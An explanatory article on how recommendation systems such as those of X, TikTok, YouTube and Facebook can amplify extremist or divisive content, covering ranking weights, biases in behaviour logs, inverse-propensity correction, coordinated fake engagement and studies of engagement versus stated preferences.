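# How recommendation systems come to amplify extremist content, and how to detect the drift early

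## How a feed is built, and what amplification and drift mean

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X, and the rows of films on Disney+, all without the user typing a query. Early recommenders, in the 1990s, relied on collaborative filtering, which matched people who had made similar choices and suggested to each what the others had enjoyed. Most current systems predict engagement (recorded reactions such as watch time, likes, comments and shares) and put the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top.

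For years critics have worried that this practice amplifies extremist content, meaning material that promotes or justifies violence or hatred against a group. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey by academics and platform staff, cites documented cases of far-right and Islamist radicalization in which online recommendations played a part, alongside chat rooms, personal relationships and the person's own searches. The survey describes the larger studies of that time as too weak in design to settle whether recommenders radicalize people in large numbers. Much of the argument since then depends on which part of the system a study looked at and what it compared the feed with, so this section first explains how a feed is built.

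### From upload to a stranger's feed

Suppose a man with 300 followers posts a ten-minute video on X. He describes the immigrants in his town as an occupying force and tells residents to "get ready", without saying for what. X has published much of its code, so its feed is convenient to follow in detail.

The video enters the pool of items the system may recommend. In the general design that Stray and colleagues describe, moderation has already removed items that violate the platform's policies. But moderators and classifiers miss some violations, and this video is ambiguous enough to stay in.

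When a stranger opens the app, the system has to quickly narrow millions or even billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. This stage is called candidate retrieval. In the notes to its public code, X (2026) describes two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a similarity search across everyone else's posts. The stranger doesn't follow the man who posted the video, so only the search can retrieve it.

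The search compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a vector p_u, another turns each item into a vector q_i of the same length, and training adjusts both networks so that the product p_u · q_i is large for items the user is likely to engage with. Users with similar histories therefore get vectors close to each other and to those of the items that similar users watched. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this two-network arrangement the standard design. Engineers don't have to specify what the numbers stand for, so if people who watch hostile videos about immigrants behave alike, training can represent that pattern as a direction in the vector space, whether or not anyone intended it.

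A new video has no reactions yet, so the system has to build its vector from other information, such as its text and author. Platforms may also give new posts a trial. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code X published in August 2026, the system can lift one post at a time from a small account to around fifteenth place in a feed, if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions. The simulated short-video platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) uses a cruder trial. It shows each video to a random 200 to 500 viewers, adds it to the general pool if more than 15% of them engage, and distributes it globally once reactions pass 100 an hour. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but under them a video shown to 300 people needs only 46 reactions to enter the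 general pool, so its reach depends a good deal on who those people are.

The candidates then go to the ranker, the model that scores each of them for this one user. The usual score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

s(u,i) = Σ w_k · P(reaction k | user u, item i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, k is the kind of reaction, and w_k is the weight the company gives to that kind. The trade outlet Social Media Today, citing an analysis by Business Insider, listed some of X's weights as of August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −31 for a block and −234 for a report.

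The same video can score very differently for two viewers, as this example with invented probabilities shows. The model predicts a 10% chance that Anna will like the video, 4% that she will reply, 1% that she will copy the link and 0.05% that she will report it. Her score for it is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.117, or about 0.33. Ben is just as likely to like it, but his chances are 1% for a reply, 0.1% for a copied link and 0.2% for a report, so his score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.468, or about −0.35. The video may rank high in Anna's feed and not appear in Ben's. Just over half of the gap between their scores comes from a difference of 0.15 percentage points in the predicted chance of a report, which the model has to estimate from very few actual reports.

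*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will react, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already collected. People often misread the weights as applying to those counts. After the August release, for example, some claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Rare reactions also need large weights to have any effect on the total.

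Other companies build their rankers differently. The Disney+ ranker in *DRanker* (2026) predicts only whether someone will engage with a title and for how long. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, trains another model to combine the predictions (He, 2025, *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*). YouTube ranks its home page and its watch page separately, and *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) lists the video now playing among the inputs to the watch-page ranking. A video could therefore be rare on home pages but common beside similar videos, so an audit of one page would miss what happens on the other.

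After scoring, the system re-orders the list one last time, looking at it as a whole. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from strangers, meaning accounts the viewer does not follow, lose a quarter of their score, and a further step spreads out posts that resemble one another. The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35, because some of the 50 fail a last visibility check. That check is stricter for strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 rules that apply only when the viewer does not follow the author. Our video might pass the check for the man's 300 followers and fail it for everyone else.

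If the video reaches the stranger's screen, the platform records that it showed the video and what the stranger did next. These records make up the behaviour log, which is used to train the next ranker. The log holds no reactions to the thousands of items the stranger never saw, a distortion known as exposure bias. Disney+ gathers new training examples every day, keeps several months of them, and retrains its model frequently during the week. On that schedule, one person's reaction on Monday can affect what other people see later that week.

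Some companies are now merging these stages. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that replaces the whole sequence and handled a quarter of the app's requests at the time of the report. YouTube has launched *PLUM* (2025), which adapts a language model to do the retrieval. Merging probably makes audits harder, because engineers have fewer points at which they can see where a video gained or lost its place in the feed.

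### Illegal, rule-breaking, borderline, partisan

People use "extreme" for several sorts of content that platforms treat in quite different ways.

Illegal content breaks a country's law, so what counts as illegal varies by country. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States. Rule-breaking content may be lawful but violates the platform's published rules, and the platform removes what it finds. Borderline content breaks neither the law nor the removal rules, but the platform considers it harmful. Platforms often demote such content, which means lowering its score so that fewer people see it. Merely partisan content takes a political side, and the platform does not object to it, even if it is crude. A stump speech for a hard-line party normally falls into this category. Extremist content can be illegal, rule-breaking or borderline, depending on its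 wording and the country.

We can learn little about terrorist propaganda from a finding about partisan posts, partly because different systems act on the two kinds of content. When researchers find hardly any illegal videos in people's feeds, that may be because moderators removed them, and the ranker might still favour any that moderators miss. The reach of borderline videos is the net effect of predicted engagement, which raises it, and deliberate demotion by the platform, which lowers it. Partisan posts mostly escape both removal and demotion, so their reach is better evidence of how the ranker behaves without those interventions, though it is poor evidence of what happens to material that viewers report.

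A sample of a few thousand posts is large enough to study partisan content but may contain no illegal posts. Each platform also sets its own definition of borderline content, so two companies' figures for views of borderline content can't be compared without their definitions, and a company can improve its figure by narrowing the definition.

The harms also differ. Stray and colleagues distinguish polarization, a hardening of political divisions across a population, from radicalization, in which a small number of people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence. A feed full of partisan posts might greatly increase polarization without increasing radicalization. If a feed sent violent propaganda to one user in ten thousand, the effects would hardly show up in a survey of political attitudes.

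### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure that a recommender gives content, relative to a stated baseline. In an invented example, Nadia watches 200 recommended videos in a week, and 6 of them (3%) are borderline. Whether that 3% reflects amplification depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Borderline share in the baseline | Share in Nadia's recommended feed | Ratio |
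|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of the accounts she follows | 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Random draw from all uploads | 0.5% | 3% | 6 |
| Results of her own searches | 3% | 3% | 1 |

Nadia's feed shows less borderline content than a chronological feed would, six times as much as a random draw from the platform's stock, and the same amount as her searches. All three ratios are correct, but they answer different questions. The chronological comparison shows what she would get if the platform stopped ranking the accounts she chose to follow, some of which are angry and post a lot. The random draw shows how far her feed departs from the platform's stock, though nobody would want to watch a random feed, and any system that responded to her interests would depart from it. Her searches are a proxy for what she wants when she has to ask for it.

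Counting views instead of shares can reverse the result again. If Nadia would have watched only 40 videos in the chronological feed, 5% of them, or 2 videos, would have been borderline, compared with the 6 she actually saw. The recommender tripled the number of borderline videos she saw because it kept her watching, even though it cut their share of her viewing to 0.6 of the baseline.

In the 2024 version of their survey, Stray and colleagues object that amplification is poorly defined for most recommenders. The objection is a strong one because an app whose main screen has always been a recommended feed has no unranked version to compare against. The recommender also influences the other baselines. Nadia may follow those angry accounts because the app once suggested them, and something in her feed may have prompted her searches. De Pasquale and colleagues describe recommended content as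 the overwhelming majority of what people now consume, which leaves little behaviour that recommenders have not influenced.

Still, the objection weakens a bare claim that "the algorithm amplifies extremism" more than it weakens a comparison with a named alternative. Someone can test the claim that "this feed shows Nadia a smaller share of borderline videos than a chronological one would," although the result wouldn't establish what a third kind of feed would do.

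Reading the code doesn't reveal amplification either. In 2023, Twitter (now X) multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the resulting gain in reach could have been less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, and that only an experiment on the platform could measure it.

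### Four things called drift

Amplification compares two feeds. Drift compares one feed with its own past, and people use the word for at least four different changes.

The model may change, either because engineers alter the weights or because retraining alters the predictions while the weights stay the same. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who follows each release of X's code, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. This is one reader's account and needs checking against the code. If it is right, the penalty grew in points but shrank relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79, because the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months.

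The content pool may change while the model stays the same. After a terrorist attack, people upload more videos about the attackers' religion, so the same model has more of them to rank. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators also move towards formats known to draw engagement, including emotionally charged and sensational ones.

Users may change because an election alters what people click on or a new group joins the platform. The ranker will then show a different mix, even if it responds to users exactly as before.

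Lastly, one user's feed may narrow to a single subject while the platform's totals stay the same. Suppose 1,000 users each see 100 videos a month, including one borderline video. Six months later, they each still see 100 videos, but ten of them see 50 borderline videos each, and the other 990 see 500 in total. Borderline videos make up 1% of views across the platform in both months.

Unlike the others, this narrowing describes where a change appears without specifying its cause. The causes are also hard to separate. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, the recommender, the users and the creators each have a state that changes over time. What the recommender shows affects the next state of the users and creators, and their behaviour then affects the recommender.

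From here on, "harmful drift" means a rise over time in the share of harmful content the recommender shows, to all users or to one group, whatever the cause. A surge of hateful uploads that the ranker passes on to viewers counts, even if no engineer changed anything. So does the case of the ten users, although the platform's average never moved. New weights that leave the share of harmful content unchanged do not count, nor does a feed that narrows to a harmless topic such as sourdough. Harmful drift can also occur without amplification. If the borderline share of Nadia's feed rises from 3% to 4% while her chronological feed stays at 5%, the recommender has become worse, even though it still shows her a smaller share than the baseline would.

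## Bias in the behaviour logs that train the ranker

Engineers repeatedly retrain the ranker on a behaviour log that covers a small and unrepresentative part of what people would like, dislike or ignore. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) defines data bias as a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one on which the model should perform well. For a feed, the second distribution would be every user's reaction to every item, which no platform has.

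### Five biases and which way they push

Selection bias arises because people choose what to react to. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers asked users to rate randomly chosen items and compared these ratings with those of items the users had picked themselves. People tended to pick things they liked, and they were more likely to leave a rating when an item was very good or very bad. A model trained on ratings of the picked items will therefore overestimate how much people would like the rest.

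People on a social feed also choose how often to react, and a few react constantly. The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* summarises research on 52 million Facebook users, in which the most active 3% made 52% of the likes, shares, other reactions and comments. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report that hyperactive accounts were far more partisan on average than normal users. They also describe a 2016 internal presentation, according to which extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook, where hyperactive members had disproportionate influence. If people who like extremist content react more often than other users, the log will contain a disproportionate number of their likes.

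Behaviour logs can also hide demand for extremist content, because users choose which reactions to leave. Someone who agrees with a hateful video may watch it to the end but not like it because colleagues would see the like. Opponents who comment and report may then outnumber sympathisers in the logged reactions, even if the audience contains at least as many sympathisers.

Exposure bias makes a missing reaction ambiguous. Chen and colleagues point out that the person may not have been interested or may never have seen the item. Logs of likes and clicks contain few explicit dislikes, so engineers often train the model to treat missing reactions as refusals. An extremist video from a tiny account then looks unwanted, even though hardly anyone has had the chance to watch it. Once the ranker starts showing the video mainly to its fans, the error reverses. The video looks more widely appealing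 than it is, because the fans engage and the log contains very few of the people who would have scrolled past.

People also react more to posts near the top of a list, partly because they see them and partly because they trust the order, a tendency called position bias. Suppose everyone looks at the first post, one person in five looks at the tenth, and 10% of those who look at either post like it. The logged like rate is then 10% for the first post and 2% for the tenth, so a model that ignores position learns that the first is five times as appealing. Such a model overrates a hateful video if a burst of likes from fans lifted it to the top, but underrates it if the platform demoted it, because videos low in the feed collect few likes.

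Conformity bias occurs when seeing other people's opinions changes the feedback users give. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow a different distribution once people have seen what others think. A viewer who is unsure about a video blaming immigrants for a crime might like it after seeing 20,000 likes and many admiring comments, and the model is then trained on that response as if it were the viewer's independent judgement. Critical comments could also discourage people from liking the video.

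Popularity bias is an error in the recommendations, but it comes from the uneven log. A small share of items draws most of the reactions, and a model trained on those reactions recommends these items even more often than their popularity justifies. Extremist items are mostly recommended less as a result, because few people want them. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that people with a taste for obscure films were recommended mostly popular ones. Popularity bias increases recommendations of extremist material only when that material is already popular, as footage of an attack might be within hours.

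Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated how far niche appeal alone can limit the spread of extreme content. They gave 600 simulated users a catalogue of 600 items on five political topics, and the far-left and far-right topics each appealed to only a few users. The system recommended items that the ten most similar users had consumed. When users picked at random from the recommendations, as many test accounts do, far-left and far-right items took up a growing share of them. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from roughly 13% to around 17% over 20 steps.

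When the users picked according to their tastes, the result reversed. Whatever their starting point, they never consumed more extreme content than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue, and on average the recommender reduced how much they consumed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried one set of parameters and present the model as showing that this outcome is possible. Their simulation gives each user about 60 rounds of recommendations, so it leaves out the minority of extremely active users.

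### A thousand enthusiasts

An invented platform with 100,000 users shows what such a minority does to the log. A thousand of them are enthusiasts for extremist clips.

| Group | People | Clips shown to each | Total showings | Engagement rate | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 1 | 99,000 | 2% | 1,980 |
| Whole log | 100,000 | – | 149,000 | 14.8% | 21,980 |

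The average engagement rate across users is (1,000 × 40% + 99,000 × 2%) / 100,000, or about 2.4%. The rate calculated from the log is six times as high, although every record is accurate. Enthusiasts are 1% of users but account for a third of the showings and 91% of the engagement.

Now suppose everyone has an 8% chance of engaging with a cooking clip. A ranker that used only the averages in the log would put extremist clips above cooking clips for all 100,000 people, even though 99,000 of them are four times as likely to engage with cooking clips.

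Real rankers personalise their predictions, which removes most of this error for people with a long history. A model that can distinguish the two groups will correctly predict about 40% for the enthusiasts and 2% for the others. The hyperactive minority then has much less influence on what the majority sees than the raw totals suggest.

But correct predictions don't protect the enthusiasts. At 40%, extremist clips outrank cooking clips for them, so they get more extremist clips. In preliminary findings against TikTok, quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), the European Commission described the same pattern, in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission was concerned with videos about sadness, self-harm and body image, but the pattern could arise with any subject.

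Personalisation also does little for people the model knows nothing about. A simple model makes the reason visible. In Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, the predicted reaction of user u to item i is

ŷ(u,i) = v_u · w_i + a_u + b_i + c

Here v_u and w_i are the user's and the item's vectors, a_u and b_i are their offsets, and c is an offset common to all. A new user has no reactions from which to fit v_u or a_u, and training penalises long vectors, so v_u stays near zero. The prediction is then roughly b_i + c, the clip's general appeal as estimated from the log.

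In the worst case that fallback is 14.8%, but it comes closer to 2.4% if training has attributed the enthusiasts' engagement to their own vectors rather than to the clip's offset. So the prediction for a newcomer depends on how well the model accounts for other people's behaviour. Platforms can also use a newcomer's language and location, or the first reactions of earlier newcomers, which should reduce the error.

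A short viewing history corrects this estimate slowly. Suppose the model starts every user at 14.8% and gives that starting rate the weight of 20 clips. If someone ignores their first five extremist clips, their predicted rate is 20 × 14.8% / 25, or 11.8%, which is still higher than the rate for cooking. They would have to ignore about 17 clips in total before the prediction fell to 8%.

Some audits of live platforms fit this account. Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews studies from the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. On X, test accounts that followed nobody saw disproportionately right-leaning posts. In a TikTok study, nine of 13 test accounts saw content about the AfD, a far-right German party, before content about any other party, and almost all of this AfD content came from fan pages. Fans who react a lot could produce this result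 through the log, but so could a large supply of fan videos or a deliberate choice by the company, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations using test accounts alone. Only some of the partisan content was extreme.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

If a platform knows how likely it was to show each clip to each person, it can undo the skew by giving more weight to responses to clips it was less likely to show. Pollsters do something similar. If they reach one pensioner in two but only one young person in a hundred, they count each pensioner's answer twice and each young person's a hundred times.

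Let y_ui be 1 if user u would engage with clip i on seeing it, and 0 if not. With U users and I clips, the quantity of interest is the average over all pairs:

R = (1 / UI) Σ y_ui

The platform observes y_ui only for the pairs where it showed the clip. Let O_ui be 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, and let P_ui be the probability that O_ui is 1. This probability is called the propensity. The inverse-propensity estimate divides each observed reaction by it:

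R̂ = (1 / UI) Σ O_ui · y_ui / P_ui

The average value of O_ui is P_ui, so each term averages P_ui · y_ui / P_ui = y_ui, and the estimate is right on average. Schnabel and colleagues prove this for any way of choosing what to show, as long as every propensity is above zero. If the ranker would never show a clip to some group, no weight can recover that group's opinion of it.

Suppose the example's pool contains 100 extremist clips and the platform picks at random within each group. An enthusiast sees 50 of the 100, so the propensity is 0.5 and each engagement counts as 2. Everyone else sees one clip, so the propensity is 0.01 and each engagement counts as 100. The weighted total is 20,000 × 2 + 1,980 × 100, or 238,000. Dividing by the 10 million pairs of users and clips gives 2.4%.

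Engineers can use the same weights in training by multiplying the error on each record by 1/P_ui. Schnabel and colleagues trained a model this way on 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, then tested it on songs picked at random. The mean squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coats in a simulated shop, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. Both tests used fixed data, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) warns that few researchers check whether such corrections still work after repeated retraining.

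Weighting each engagement by the inverse of the probability that the item was shown gives unstable estimates when that probability is small. Suppose a platform shows a clip to each of its 100,000 users with a probability of 1 in 10,000. About ten people see it, and each engagement counts as 10,000. If the true engagement rate is 2%, then about four times out of five nobody engages and the estimate is 0%, while one engagement gives an estimate of 10% and two give 20%. The estimates average 2%, but any single one is nearly useless. Estimates for extremist clips are likely to have this problem among ordinary users, because a ranker that works well seldom shows them such clips.

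Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs also often makes the estimate less variable. With both changes and a cap of 20, the example gives 3.8%, which is still much better than 14.8%. However, the cap reduces the influence of the ordinary users whom the log already under-represents.

A platform usually has to estimate the propensities, because what users are shown depends on searches, friends' shares and older versions of the ranker, and its estimates can be wrong. If it put the ordinary users' propensity at 2% when it was really 1%, the propensity-weighted estimate would drop from 2.4% to 1.4%. Schnabel and colleagues found that even poorly estimated propensities gave better results in their tests than making no correction. Nine years later, *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations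 via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still described setting propensities properly as a major challenge.

### Ambiguous reactions and missing dislikes

Weighting corrects for differences in which posts users were shown, but engineers still have to guess what a reaction meant. A woman who watches a beheading threat for 40 seconds because she is too shocked to scroll produces the same log entry as a man who watches for 40 seconds because he admires it. Furious and grateful replies are both counted as replies, so a model may predict replies accurately and still be wrong about what people want to see.

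Internal Facebook research in 2018 found that posts with many angry emoji reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and toxic political content, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. Users also said in surveys that they disliked seeing the emoji on their own posts, and Facebook eventually cut its weight in the ranking to zero. This stopped the ranking from rewarding anger, but it also discarded the reactions of people who were angry about, say, a factory poisoning a river and wanted others to know.

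Ambiguous behaviour logs can also lead a model to underrate extremist items. A sympathiser may skip a propaganda video within two seconds because he has seen it before, but the skip will look like boredom in the log.

Clear negative feedback would settle many of these cases, but it is rare. Most people who dislike a video just scroll on, as do people who are tired or have to leave. Suppose 0.05% of viewers would report one video and 0.2% would report another. After 1,000 showings, the chance of having no reports is about 61% for the first video and 14% for the second. So the model often can't distinguish a video that offends four times as many people from a milder one until thousands have seen it.

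The skew in exposure makes this worse. If the enthusiasts in the example never report extremist clips and 0.2% of everyone else's showings lead to a report, the log contains 198 reports in 149,000 showings. That is a rate of 0.13%, compared with 0.2% when averaged over people. The log overstates engagement with the clips sixfold and understates objections to them by a third.

### Fake and coordinated engagement

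Each record in the log is a labelled example in training, so a like from a fake account is a false label. A like from a real person who was told to give it is also misleading, because it reflects the instruction more than the video. De Pasquale and colleagues note that recommenders promote items that get early engagement, which gives people a reason to use click farms and bots.

In Romania's 2024 presidential election, Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent candidate, became prominent on TikTok shortly before the first round. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described a sophisticated campaign to manipulate TikTok's algorithm. Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* quotes the agency attributing his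 visibility to coordinated networks of accounts and to influencers who took disguised payments. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, TikTok identified a network of inauthentic accounts that relied more on comments than on videos. VSquare also describes volunteers taking part through a Telegram channel. As of October 2026 the European Union's inquiry was still open, and *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (Hodea, 2026) put the possible fine at up to 6% of TikTok's global turnover.

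DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) reports that likes on Georgescu's own account grew by 1,496% in November, comments by 1,581% and shares by 1,146%, while he uploaded 29% fewer videos than in October. A team that saw reactions multiply while uploads fell would have good reason to check which accounts were reacting. It couldn't conclude much from the totals alone, since a real surge of interest before a vote might look the same.

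Outsiders can't tell how much of this engagement went into training TikTok's models. If any did, banning the accounts afterwards would not by itself have undone the effect. The false labels stay in the training data until someone deletes them or they become too old to use, and a model already trained on them keeps what it learned until engineers retrain it.

Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't remove false labels and can increase their effect. Suppose 500 fake accounts that look like ordinary users join the invented platform, and each engages with one extremist clip. The raw average in the log rises only from 14.8% to 15.0%. The weighted estimate rises by about a fifth, from 2.4% to 2.9%, because each fake reaction counts as 100. A team that plans to weight its log therefore needs to look for fake accounts first.

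Coordination by real people is harder to deal with. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) proposes that listeners coordinate to steer music recommendations towards emerging artists, which few people would call an attack. A platform can avoid judging motives by limiting any one person's influence. Facebook announced a narrow version of this, applying only to links, in *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed* (Mosseri, 2017). The company said it would reduce the influence of a "tiny group" who shared vast numbers of public posts each day.

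A broader proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of any content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against coordinated manipulation. As Horwitz and Seetharaman report, senior executives objected that it would be unfair to people who were simply keen, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Mark Zuckerberg approved the measure but cut its weighting by 80%.

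## Why predicted engagement can favour extreme content

Even if a platform corrected every bias in its behaviour log and its ranker predicted each person's reactions perfectly, the ranker could still promote extreme content. This is because engineers choose which reactions count towards a post's score and how much weight each one gets. If extreme posts draw the reactions with the largest weights, accurate predictions will put those posts at the top.

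### Two posts and the weight on comments

A ranker has to order two posts for an invented user, Clara. One is a neighbour's photo of a mended church roof, and the other demands that residents drive refugees out of the town. Clara has a 10% chance of liking the photo and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it. She has a 3% chance of liking the post about refugees and a 2% chance of commenting on it, probably to object. The ranker predicts all four probabilities correctly.

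If a like is worth 1 and a comment is worth w, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.005w and the other post scores 0.03 + 0.02w.

| Weight on a comment | Church roof | Refugees | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | Church roof |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | Church roof |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.13 | Refugees |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.63 | Refugees |

The order reverses when the weight passes about 4.7. Better data wouldn't change this, since the predictions are already right.

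### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the point system: 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a comment could count as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so a long insult could earn as many points as a long thank-you.

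The company made the change because comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and research suggested that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being. Staff set the weights in little more than a month, partly by asking 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of interaction they found meaningful. The new target slowed the fall in comments.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. A Facebook researcher then checked BuzzFeed's links and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of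 other popular publishers. The ranking may not have caused this correlation, since a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

The same change also reduced the reach of publishers in general, because it favoured posts from friends and family. In the first half of 2018, the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic, while BuzzFeed lost 13% and ABC News lost 12%. Facebook told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some of them had been growing for decades.

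*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) reports a small-scale test of a similar change. The researchers showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked one article and reported whether they would like or share it. In one version, a click earned an article one point and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other, a like or share earned 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers saw separate rankings.

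Under the second version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on the most partisan articles from their own side. In an earlier round, about half of the people with strong views said they would like or share what they read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else, so rewarding likes and shares gave people with strong views extra influence. The experiment changed the reward and the personalisation together, but simulations suggested that both contributed and that personalisation mattered more. The articles came from news outlets, so "extreme" here mostly means strongly partisan.

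### Engagement near the line of prohibition

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a November 2018 note (Facebook, 2020) that wherever the company draws the line for what it allows, people engage more on average as content gets close to that line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He reported this pattern for revealing photos and for offensive posts that fell just short of the company's definition of hate speech.

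If posts draw more engagement the closer they come to the line between allowed and banned content, stricter rules alone won't remove the incentive to provoke. If Facebook banned the most provocative posts it now allows, the posts just inside the new line would draw the most engagement. Zuckerberg's answer was to demote posts more the closer they came to the line. The demotion has to outweigh the extra engagement. If a post near the line has twice the predicted engagement of a milder one, halving its score only makes the two equal.

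Zuckerberg did not say how large the rise was or who had seen the posts. If the ranker had shown borderline posts mainly to people who enjoy them, this exposure bias would also raise average engagement. But it would not as easily explain why people told the company they disliked posts they had engaged with.

### What people react to and what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten chosen by Twitter's ranker and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's judgments of the two sets. They preregistered their hypotheses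 and analysis.

The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, with the standard deviation based on the chronological feed's ratings. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Hostility to political opponents was 0.24 higher, and readers felt 0.17 worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore increased engagement, as intended, while selecting political tweets that people wanted less.

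When Milli and colleagues re-ordered the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new order removed tweets from the reader's opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore do little to reduce hostility they approve of.

The audit covered partisan hostility, which is much more common than extremist content, and compared the feeds at a single point in time. In the preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) add that the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Twitter had also trained its ranker on its own logs, so the results combine the effects of the engagement target and biased data.

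Replies may explain part of the gap. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X reported, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30). Among these posts, the ranker had a slight tendency to favour those that conflicted with the user's values (−0.15), and the mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

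Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and by August 2026 X gave it ten times the weight. A user who often argues with posts she hates could therefore be shown more of them. The study presents this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and its records of individual behaviour contained only 961 reactions from 149 people.

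Researchers inside Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had reached a similar conclusion. In March 2026 the BBC published extracts from internal documents supplied by Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta. One study found that people react more to posts that touch on their moral beliefs, especially if the posts outrage them. According to the study, the company's algorithms treated this disproportionate engagement as a sign that users liked the content and wanted more.

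Some of this material is old. One passage, which compares the company's practice to feeding users "fast-food", matches a November 2018 memo that Metz quoted in 2021. That passage is better evidence of what the company knew in 2018 than of how its ranker works now.

According to another document, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels, Instagram's short videos, than in comments on the main Instagram feed, and hate speech was 19% more prevalent. These figures describe the comments and don't establish that hostile videos drew 75% more engagement.

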